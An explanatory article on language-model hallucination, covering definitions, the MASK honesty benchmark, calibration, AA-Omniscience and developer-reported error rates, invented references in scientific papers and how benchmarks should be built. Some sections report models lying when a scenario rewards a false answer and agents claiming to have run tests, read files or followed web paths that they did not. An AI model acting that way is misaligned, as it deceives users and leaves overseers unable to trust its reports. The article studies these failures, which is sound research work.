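# Reducing hallucinations in language models: the calls for outside research, what remains unsolved, and why there is no single fix

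## What is a hallucination, and what could a model do instead?

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a language model that is false, or that the material supplied to the model does not support. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by predicting, piece by piece, which text is likely to come next. Their false sentences are as fluent as their true ones, so a reader who does not already know the answer often cannot tell them apart.

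In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech report asking three chatbots on 11 November 2025 what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which does not fit the letters, and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. The letters do fit the Production Guild of Great Britain, which appears in the paper's diagram. None of the chatbots said it did not know or asked where the user had seen the initials.

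These are factuality errors, which contradict facts about the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. A faithfulness error contradicts, or goes beyond, the documents or instructions that the model received. In another example from the paper, a news article reports that a company earned $2.1 billion in a quarter and missed the $2.3 billion that analysts expected, but the model writes in its summary that the company exceeded expectations. A response can contain one kind of error without the other, as when a model accurately summarizes a false article.

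### Lies, reasoning slips and confabulations

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. As a measurable stand-in for a model's belief, they used the answer it gave when asked about the same fact three times in neutral terms, provided that answer was stable. They also asked about the fact in a scenario that rewards a false answer. A model has lied by this definition if it gives the right US poverty rate in reply to the neutral questions and a wrong one under pressure, but it is only mistaken if it gives the same wrong rate throughout. Across 27 models from early 2025 or earlier, accuracy rose with the amount of computation spent on training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). Mistakes and lying are therefore separate problems, and a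 developer can reduce one without reducing the other.

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines deception by its effect on the recipient rather than by intent, because the field has not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models.

In a reasoning slip, the model has all the information it needs but gets a step wrong. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a sum in which Nick has ten apples, sells four, eats half of the rest and buys two more. The model correctly gets to three apples, but then adds the two new ones to six and concludes that Nick has eight. Brunello classes this as a type of hallucination called logical inconsistency. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, treat systematic failures of reasoning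 separately because they have a different cause. The wrong total is a plausible falsehood under either classification, but it needs a different repair from a gap in knowledge. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, a question a web search would not help with, and got "2" or "3". The related model DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and found one.

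Some researchers would drop the word "hallucination". In psychiatry it means a perception without a stimulus, and a language model answering a question perceives nothing. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, proposed "confabulation" as a better metaphor, after the clinical term for false accounts that patients produce to fill gaps in memory, with no intent to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) also favours the term, among other reasons because it is more sensitive to people with mental health disorders. NIST, the US standards agency, has an entry for "confabulation" in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), with a footnote recording the complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human traits to machines. But confabulation is also a human trait, and *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* finds that the human and machine versions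 are alike only in observable behaviour, since the underlying mechanisms differ.

Researchers also disagree about the newer term, "confabulation". Farquhar and colleagues use it for a wrong answer that is also arbitrary. For example, when asked the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the word for errors that persist through every rewording they try. By that definition, the sotorasib error would not be a confabulation, because it comes and goes. "Hallucination" remains the common word, and its meaning is at least as stable.

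### How a model learns to answer

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict each word in an enormous body of text from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives DEEPSEEK as D/EEP/SEE/K, which helps explain the trouble with counting its letters. Each prediction is a set of probabilities over the possible next tokens, and training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that came next. Brunello puts the text at roughly 2 to 15 trillion tokens for small open models from 2024 such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2, compared with about 6 billion for all of Wikipedia. Nobody can check that much text for errors. Even with error-free text, training would still favor likely continuations, which need not be true. A pretrained model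 given "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" will tend to produce a date, because dates follow such words, even if his birthday appeared nowhere in the training text.

The second stage, post-training, turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good replies, then commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, people or automated graders score them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. A model can learn to reply "I don't know" at this stage, depending on which answers score well, and Kalai and colleagues credit the later stages with large reductions in hallucination. Developers also choose between candidate models by their results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Proposals for error penalties and open rubrics aim to change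 this by deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question.

### Four possible responses

A model asked about PGGB could answer correctly, or wrongly, as all three chatbots did. It could also abstain by declining to answer, saying "I don't know" or asking for more information. Or it could answer but express doubt, as in "possibly the Production Guild of Great Britain, but I am not certain."

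Answers that express doubt are hard to classify because they too can be right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues leave them out and use three categories (correct, incorrect and abstain), which they describe as a deliberate simplification. Kim and colleagues group them with abstentions as "expressed uncertainty" because both warn the reader. In their view, a wrong answer that comes with a warning is an error but not a hallucination.

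Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, with abstentions counted as failures. If a model faces 100 questions, gets 60 right and 25 wrong, and abstains on 15, its accuracy is 60%. Its hallucination rate, the share of responses that are hallucinated, is 25% of all 100 questions or 29% of the 85 it attempted, so a published rate is hard to interpret without knowing which total it uses. If the model instead guesses on the 15 questions it skipped and gets three right, its accuracy rises to 63%, but its false answers also rise, from 25 to 37.

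Abstaining has drawbacks too. In *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) list evasive "I don't know" replies as a separate defect, which they call under-informativeness. Whether a model should answer or abstain depends on how likely it is to be right, so it needs a calibrated estimate of that likelihood.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The model may state its confidence in the answer, or the probability it assigns to the answer may imply it. Similarly, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and 50 at 60%. If 45 of the first group and 30 of the second are correct, the model is perfectly calibrated. If only 30 of the first group are correct, it is badly overconfident in those answers.

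Calibration alone does not make a model useful. A second model that attached 75% confidence to all 100 answers and got 75 right would be as well calibrated as the first and make the same number of errors. But a user who acts only on answers with at least 90% confidence could use half of the first model's answers and none of the second's. Post-training can also worsen calibration. In OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the model was less so after reinforcement learning.

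### Why the definition is unsettled

"Hallucination" originally had a narrower meaning. Researchers in machine translation used it for output disconnected from the sentence being translated, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), by Ji and colleagues, gave what it called the most inclusive and standard definition: content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". In this older sense, a summary contains a hallucination if it adds a fact that the article lacks, even a true one. The meaning widened to include factual errors once people began asking chatbots questions without a source document.

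Researchers in the two traditions still disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues imagine giving a model the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asking where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarisation might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher on general question answering might call it correct.

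Their remedy is to make every test specify its reference world (the article, a database, the real world), what part of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. A grader then splits the answer into individual claims and marks each one true, false or unknown. The answer counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. This makes it easier to see where a dispute lies, though it cannot settle which reference world a user had in mind.

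Splitting an answer into claims creates difficulties. The Murakami answer contains a false claim, that he won the prize, and a true one, that his novels explore alienation. If one false claim makes the whole answer a hallucination, a two-page biography with a single wrong date is scored the same as one that is invented throughout. Kalai and colleagues use this rule for their mathematics but concede that degrees of hallucination would be more natural for long answers. Vague claims are even harder to grade, because graders may not agree on what would make them false. The 2026 paper by the same researchers reasons about an abstract set of errors and doesn't decide which borderline cases belong in it. That is reasonable for a theorem, but anyone measuring a real model has to decide.

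Researchers disagree about whether a claim that nobody can check is a hallucination. Brunello gives the example of an answer in which unicorns roamed the plains of Atlantis around 10,000 BC, and classifies it as "factual fabrication", a kind of hallucination. Zhang and colleagues also treat all unverifiable content as hallucination, to keep the standard clear, but grant that many people would exempt something like an idea for a research paper. Liu and colleagues would mark a claim as unknown if it cannot be evaluated, and would not automatically count it as a hallucination. The same model could therefore get different hallucination rates on the same questions, depending on the definition.

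Researchers also disagree about how to classify hallucinations. The oldest scheme separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. Kalai and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, use "extrinsic" for statements that contradict the training data or external reality. A true statement that the source neither confirms nor refutes is therefore an extrinsic hallucination under the first definition but not a hallucination under the second. Zhang and colleagues divide hallucinations into conflicts with the user's input, with established fact and with the model's own earlier words, as when an answer about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, first names Adam Silver and later his predecessor, Stern. *HACK* (2025) lists other schemes, which sort hallucinations by the task or by how out of date the information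 is.

Kim and colleagues audited the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025, and found that 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors, of whom 23 agreed that hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty and four reported having done so in their own work. The survey is small, but the audit alone shows that papers define hallucination differently, so two papers that each report a 40% reduction in hallucinations may have reduced different things.

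Even their stricter definition has a gap, because the labels apply to questions rather than individual answers. They assign each label by asking the question in many wordings, some with an added instruction to admit uncertainty. If no wording produces the right answer but one produces an "I don't know", the question goes into the uncertainty category, even though the model's original answer may have been confidently false and given the user no warning.

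### What "solved" could mean

What counts as success depends on how hallucination is defined. The strictest standard, that a model make no false statements, is easy to meet on its own, since a program that always replies "I don't know" never says anything false. Kalai and colleagues describe a slightly better program, which looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and abstains on everything else. Neither program would be an acceptable replacement for a chatbot, so the standard must also require useful answers to a wide range of questions. Perfect accuracy is a different goal, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rules it out because some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

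A second standard allows a model to make false statements as long as it does not make them confidently. This fits the definition of Kim and colleagues and matches what people expect of a careful expert, who may be wrong but gives warning. The standard needs a safeguard, because a model that attached "I may be wrong" to every sentence would meet it, and its warnings would carry no information. The model has to express doubt where its errors are, which requires calibration and some ability to tell unreliable answers from reliable ones.

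The third standard is an error rate low enough for a given use. An invented acronym does little harm, as Kalai and colleagues point out, while an invented capacity limit for a lift could injure people. NIST gives the example of a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. By this standard, the same model can be good enough for one job and unfit for another. The acceptable rate depends on volume as well as stakes. If one answer in a thousand is false, a person who asks ten questions a day will rarely get a false answer, but a service that handles a million questions a day will give out about a thousand.

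## How often do current models still hallucinate?

As of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, answering from memory, gives false answers to about 5% of the questions on a hard test of specialist knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which gets more of the questions right than any other model, gives false answers to about 22%. OpenAI has reported a false-claim rate near 1% on prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations. These results are compatible because they measure different things on different questions. They also don't measure how often people copy false output into finished work.

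### A test of specialist knowledge

The test is AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025 and revised in October 2026. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. An automated program wrote the questions from authoritative publications, discarded or reworded ambiguous ones, and kept a selection that was difficult for models from many developers. One question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The models have no web access or other tools, and they are instructed to answer only if confident, because it is better to abstain than to be wrong.

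A second language model compares each answer with a reference answer. For the coal question, "24.8" counts as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0 million Btu per short ton" as incorrect. A reply that the model is not certain without checking a source counts as not attempted. Artificial Analysis turns these marks into three numbers. The first is accuracy, in its usual meaning. The net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. The third number is the hallucination rate:

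incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator is the number of questions that the model failed to answer correctly. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions, not that half of its answers were false.

In the first results, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth. The best net score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus.

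The October 2026 revision, version 1.1, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated models, dropped the 600 it had already published, added new ones and corrected others. The grader is now GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

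The two models at the top of the first two rankings got there differently. Fable 5.1 answered 68 of every 100 questions correctly, and its net score of 46 (right answers minus wrong ones) means that it got about 22 wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right. That works out at about 59 right and 5 wrong per 100 questions, or nine fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 and 17 fewer wrong ones. Argon had even fewer of both. Since its net score was no higher than third place, it cannot have answered much more than 48% of the questions correctly, and it declined or only partly answered about half.

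### GPT-5.5, the most accurate model of spring 2026

Artificial Analysis reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the original question set, 57%, but a net score of only 20. This means that of every 100 questions, it got 57 right and 37 wrong, and declined or only partly answered the other 6. Its hallucination rate was 86%, which is the 37 wrong answers divided by the 43 questions it did not get right. About 39% of the roughly 94 answers it attempted were false, not 86% as some people took the hallucination rate to mean, but that is still a lot for a model told to answer only when confident.

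By comparison, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a net score of 33, and Artificial Analysis had listed its accuracy in March as 55%. Together, these figures imply that for every 100 questions, it answered about 22 wrong and declined or partly answered 23. GPT-5.5 got two more right and 15 more wrong.

A model that often guesses can still have high accuracy, because some guesses are right. Suppose a model can reliably answer 50 of 100 questions, guesses on another 44 and gets 7 of those right, and leaves 6 blank. It would have 57 right answers and 37 wrong ones, which matches GPT-5.5's results. If it had instead declined all 50 questions it was unsure of, it would rank lower on accuracy, at 50%, even though it would have no wrong answers and its net score (right minus wrong) would be 50 instead of 20. The split between reliable answers and guesses is hypothetical, because the published results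 don't show which of GPT-5.5's right answers were guesses.

The formula for the hallucination rate can also give more accurate models higher rates, because it divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. Suppose two models each give 20 wrong answers per 100 questions, but one gets 50 right and the other gets 75 right. Their hallucination rates are 40% and 80%, even though the second model is better by ordinary standards, since it makes the same number of errors and knows more.

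News coverage of Gemini 3 Flash, another Google model, had the same problem. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported that it had a 91% hallucination rate and also tested as the most accurate model. Artificial Analysis listed 54% accuracy for the version that reasons before answering. At that accuracy, a 91% rate would mean about 42 wrong answers per 100 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the original set in September 2026, at 1%. It almost never gives a wrong answer because it almost always declines or answers partially when it lacks the right answer, not because it has more knowledge than Fable 5.1.

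The table gives results per 100 questions. Some of the numbers are calculated from the published scores, and rows may not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Original, Nov 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original, Nov 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% | 5 |
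| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Original, spring 2026 | 55 | 22 | 23 | 49% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Original, Apr 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Original, Sept 2026 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Version 1.1, Nov 2026 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Version 1.1, Nov 2026 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |

Someone choosing a model will probably find the "wrong" column most useful, read together with the "right" column. Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have the same hallucination rate, but Gemini, the newer model, gives nine fewer wrong answers and 19 more right ones.

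### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish their own factuality results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, on three benchmarks without web search or other tools: AA-Omniscience, SimpleQA Verified (a revised version of an OpenAI set of short factual questions) and 100Q-Hard (an internal set of difficult human-written questions). According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card, Anthropic's main measure was again correct answers minus incorrect ones, so guessing could lower the score.

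On 100Q-Hard, Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of the questions correctly and 27% incorrectly, and was unsure on the remaining 12.9%. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, answered 41% correctly. The AA-Omniscience formula divides false answers by all questions not answered correctly, so the hallucination rate of Mythos Preview on this set would be about 68% (27 out of 39.9). Because the test is internal, it can be used to compare how much Anthropic's models know but not to compare them with Google's, and nobody outside the company can check the questions.

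OpenAI has instead reported the share of false claims in replies to prompts that resemble real ChatGPT use. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported 9.6% for the new model and 12.9% for GPT-4o, according to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025). The number of responses with at least one major factual error fell by 44%.

Later cards covered the "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before they answer. AIGazine gives false-claim rates of 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The shares of responses with at least one major error were 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%, respectively. An AI model with web access graded the responses.

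The figures for responses are much higher because a response contains many claims. If each claim has a 0.8% chance of being false, independently of the others, a response with seven claims has about a 5.5% chance of containing at least one false claim. This calculation is only approximate, because errors cluster and the figures for responses count only major errors. Still, about one in 17 responses from GPT-5.2 Thinking contained a major error, so readers of whole answers encounter errors far more often than 0.8% suggests.

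### Invented references in scientific papers

Tests of this sort measure what models produce, but they provide little information about how many of the errors people catch. Scientific references offer a way to find out, because a cited paper either exists or does not, and databases list most existing papers.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law) hold preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review. PubMed Central holds published biomedical articles, and the study used a 10% sample of its recent papers.

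The researchers first searched for every title in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to identify entries that were probably not academic works, such as news articles, and removing these cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. Extracting the titles again and repeating the search reduced it to 1.54%. Finally, they looked up the remaining references in Google Scholar.

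Many of the unmatched references were real works with garbled titles or works that no database lists, so the researchers did not label any single reference as invented. The rate of unmatched references had been fairly steady until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The researchers treated that rate as ordinary error and counted anything above it as hallucinated.

By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued through December, the four collections would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau.

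These totals come from fabricated references spread across many papers, rather than from a few papers with wholly fabricated bibliographies. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. The typical affected paper looks normal but has one or two references that do not exist. This pattern is consistent with authors asking a model for suggestions, getting a mixture of real and invented papers, and not checking them all.

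The evidence that language models caused the rise is indirect but fairly strong. The timing fits, and invented references are more common in arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), a pattern that also holds for individual papers. Small teams and authors with few earlier publications have higher rates. When invented references name real researchers, they tend to credit people who already publish and are heavily cited, as one would expect from a system that reproduces familiar names.

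Human checks removed only a minority of the errors. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not set out to audit reference lists. The researchers also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained after peer review and editing.

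The total is probably too low. The method catches only titles that do not exist, so it misses real papers cited for things they do not say, an error the researchers consider more common and harder to detect. The researchers also accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed several papers citing a work with the same title, so an invented paper passes if enough authors copy the reference. They found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only as citations.

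The share of invented references in the literature depends on how many references authors take from models, how many of those the models made up, and how many of the made-up ones nobody removes. The rise therefore does not show that models were inventing more references per request. If authors took three times as many references from models while the models invented them half as often, the literature would still contain 50% more invented references.

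Direct tests of the models give much higher rates, because no author has had a chance to remove fake references before they are counted. In the experiments from 2023 to 2025 that Zhao and colleagues cite, between 19.9% and 91.4% of generated references were hallucinated, depending on the model and the date. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports a check of 69,557 references from ten commercial models in four academic fields. When at least three models produced the same reference, it was real 95.6% of the time, compared with a baseline of 16.5%. None of the models gave a formal reference in 3,030 responses to prompts that did not ask for one, and the paper concludes that asking for citations induces the fabrication. That is true of formal references, but a model that is not asked for any can still make false statements. In practice, asking for sources does not make an answer safer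 unless somebody looks them up.

### Agents that report work they did not do

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps with software tools, such as a web browser or a command line. Like any language model, it can make false statements about the world, but it can also make them about its own actions, such as claiming to have run a test or read a file when it did not. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) describes a simple case. A model gave a wrong date when asked about early voting. When asked which clicks led from an official government website to its information, it described a path through web pages that did not exist.

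False reports of this kind matter more as agents take on longer jobs, because the person who gave the job often sees only the closing summary. Yet most agent benchmarks don't score the summary. In AutomationBench-AA, agents work across simulated versions of business programs such as Gmail and Salesforce, and Artificial Analysis scores the final state of those programs. An agent that fails gets the same score whether it admits the failure or claims success. This is a sensible way to check whether the work got done, but it doesn't show how often agents make false reports.

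Some benchmarks come closer. In AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks, an agent has to list the files it is handing in, and the software checks that they exist, which catches claims to have submitted missing files. The agent can also abstain by declaring a task impossible and giving a reason. But the models that grade the work against a checklist are given only the submitted documents, and are told not to fail an item because they cannot open a source it cites. A well-formed citation of an invented source could therefore pass. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a legal benchmark, is stricter. Three model judges compare each document with the case files, and a task gets no credit if the document contains a material hallucination. But its published score combines hallucinations with every other kind of failure.

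Anthropic measures a related problem it calls "hallucinated input", which presumably covers cases where a model behaves as if it had received something it had not. According to Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), the company claimed "moderate improvements in factuality and rates of hallucinated input" for Claude Opus 4.7 over earlier models. Without a starting rate, this claim doesn't show how often an agent's reports are false. There is far less public evidence on that question than on factual recall, so users who depend on an agent's summary have good reason to check the work itself.

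### Do larger models and longer reasoning help?

In 2025 there was worry that hallucination was getting worse. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did worse than the earlier reasoning model o1 on PersonQA, an internal OpenAI test. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* reported that o4-mini hallucinated in 48% of its responses, about three times the rate of o1. This was partly because o4-mini was a smaller and cheaper model, but o3 was not, so the same explanation doesn't apply to it. Norman and colleagues wrote that year that the problem appeared to be worsening as models grew.

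Later results do not support this as a general rule. The best accuracy on the original AA-Omniscience questions rose from 39% in the first results of November 2025, shared by Grok 4 and GPT-5, to 57% in April 2026 and 67% in September. The best net score rose from 4.8 to 33 and then to 44, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved. Artificial Analysis had published 600 of the 6,000 questions, so developers could have trained on them, deliberately or not. But a model that would otherwise get 39% right would gain only about six points by memorising all 600. A change to the grading in August 2026 also raised scores, though Artificial Analysis (2026) called the increase slight. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain the 28-point gain in accuracy.

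Wrong answers have fallen less steadily than right answers have risen. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead soon after the benchmark appeared, with a net score of 13 and accuracy 14 points above that of Grok 4. That implies about 53 right answers and 40 wrong ones per 100 questions, so Gemini 3 Pro gave more wrong answers than the previous leader, Claude 4.1 Opus. Google's next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had almost the same accuracy but only about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Google seems to have made the model much more willing to decline to answer without teaching it many more facts.

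OpenAI's models changed in a similar way. GPT-5.5 gave 37 wrong answers per 100 questions, while GPT-6 Astra gave at most about 21. That limit follows from Astra's net score of 44 and its accuracy, which was no higher than the 65% scored by the third most accurate entry.

Larger models tend to know more. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4 ranked first in accuracy because of its size, which Elon Musk, whose company built it, had put at 3 trillion parameters. But size has much less to do with whether a model admits ignorance. In the first results, the small Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 got 39% right with a rate of 81%. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, had a better net score than several newer models that beat it on general tests. Jackson and colleagues concluded that overall intelligence does not reliably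 predict a low hallucination rate, and MiniCPM5-1B's 1% rate is an extreme example.

The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed, and the effects are small where a direct comparison is possible. Several developers let users set how long a model reasons. GPT-5.5 got 57% of the original questions right at its "xhigh" setting and 56% at "high". Claude Fable 5.1 gained one point between its two highest settings. GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse with longer reasoning, with a net score of 43 at "xhigh" and 44 at "high". Differences of one point mean very little on a test that Artificial Analysis runs once per model. Still, these results suggest that when a model already reasons at length, reasoning longer won't help it produce a fact it never learned, such as the heating value of coal coke.

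Comparisons between generations are harder to interpret because developers change many things at once. The Thinking versions of GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2 all reason at length, yet their false-claim rate rose before it fell. Invented references show the same uneven progress. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an early test in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%, but the 2026 audit of ten models found that improvement in newer models depended on the provider. A newer model is likely to know more than an older one from the same company, but buyers cannot assume that it guesses less.

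### Why the published figures disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. Artificial Analysis selects questions that are difficult for current models and removes them when they become easy, so its benchmark will always show substantial error, however good the models become. OpenAI's prompts imitate ordinary use, in which many questions are easy. GPT-5.5's 37% and GPT-5.2 Thinking's 0.8% differ mainly for this reason, and because one counts questions and the other counts claims. Neither figure predicts the error rate for a particular tax lawyer or nurse, whose questions will be harder than the average chat and probably easier than the benchmark.

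Changing the questions also makes it harder to track scores over time. Artificial Analysis warns that scores on version 1.1 are not comparable with those on the original, and says that most models score lower on the new set. Yet Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 on the original and 46 on version 1.1. Because the model was the same, the increase does not show progress. It could come from the new questions, the corrected ones or the new grader, and the published totals are not enough to tell which.

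Language models grade both versions of the test, and they make mistakes too. Jackson and colleagues chose a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for the original because it agreed better with human graders than the alternatives they tried. Version 1.1 uses an OpenAI model. The change matters most for borderline answers like "25" for 24.8, since a grader that marks such an answer incorrect rather than partially correct raises the hallucination rate and lowers the net score. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis divides the grading among judges from three developers to reduce any bias towards models from a judge's own family. AA-Omniscience has a single grader from one of the competing companies, which is not ideal, although its questions have short, definite answers that leave less room for bias.

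Some discrepancies look like errors. For Claude 4.5 Haiku, the launch announcement gave a hallucination rate of 28% and the paper 26%. More seriously, in March 2026 Artificial Analysis listed Claude 4.1 Opus with a rate of 0%, which made it look like the most reliable model. In the original results, the same model had a rate of 49%, with about 31 wrong answers per 100 questions, so the 0% was almost certainly a fault in the data or the display.

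How much a new model seems to improve depends on which earlier model it is compared with. AIGazine reported that GPT-5.2 cut hallucinations by "roughly 30 to 40 percent". From the figures it gives, the share of false claims fell by 47% relative to GPT-5.1 Thinking but by only 27% relative to GPT-5 Thinking. The share of responses with a major error fell by 34% and 21%, respectively. The falls are larger relative to GPT-5.1 because it had done worse than GPT-5. OpenAI's figures for false claims by GPT-5 also vary, from 9.6% in August 2025 to 1.1% in the later system card. The lower figure is for the Thinking version, and the two tests may have used different prompts.

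### The case for open tests that experts write

Norman and colleagues argue that three changes would make hallucination figures more trustworthy. Developers should be able to run a benchmark repeatedly on their own models before publishing a score. The questions, code and results should be open to everyone. Experts in each field should take part from the start, rather than review the results at the end.

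One argument for repeatable tests draws on a 2015 machine-learning contest. A team announced a 10.2% relative improvement over the previous best, but was later found to have submitted 200 models for scoring, more than all the other entrants combined. With that many attempts, some will do well by luck. A team that could test privately on similar questions would have less need to practise on the public ranking. Openness is easier to justify, because outsiders can find mistakes only in what they can see, as the 0% figure for Claude 4.1 Opus illustrates.

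The researchers' demand for experts came from their own experience assembling 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnosis. A political consultant with a doctorate in political science helped write the voting questions and answers. The researchers wrote the medical questions from public material, and a physician supplied plausible diagnoses afterwards. They concluded that without experts at the beginning, the resulting hallucination figures lacked validity and practical use. This is plausible, since someone who does not practise medicine may not know which details a patient's question needs before it can be answered. But 64 questions in two fields are limited evidence for a rule about all benchmarks.

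Experts are expensive, and writing questions by hand takes so much labour that Jackson and colleagues used an automated program instead. It gave them nearly a hundred times as many questions as Norman and colleagues had. An automated set can cover 42 topics and keep up with new facts, but it may include questions about things no practitioner would need to know. Expert judgement also raises a problem of definition. Norman and colleagues count an unqualified statement as a hallucination if an expert judges it incoherent, false or unverified, and "unverified" includes a statement that cites no source. Taken literally, this definition would count many of the correct answers on AA-Omniscience as hallucinations, because the models answer from memory and usually have no source to cite.

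Openness has the most serious drawback, because public questions can end up in training data, and a model can then score well by having seen the answers. Repeated use also inflates scores, even if nobody cheats, because developers keep the changes that raise them. These problems are why Artificial Analysis dropped its 600 published questions from version 1.1, and they are a strong reason not to publish a whole benchmark.

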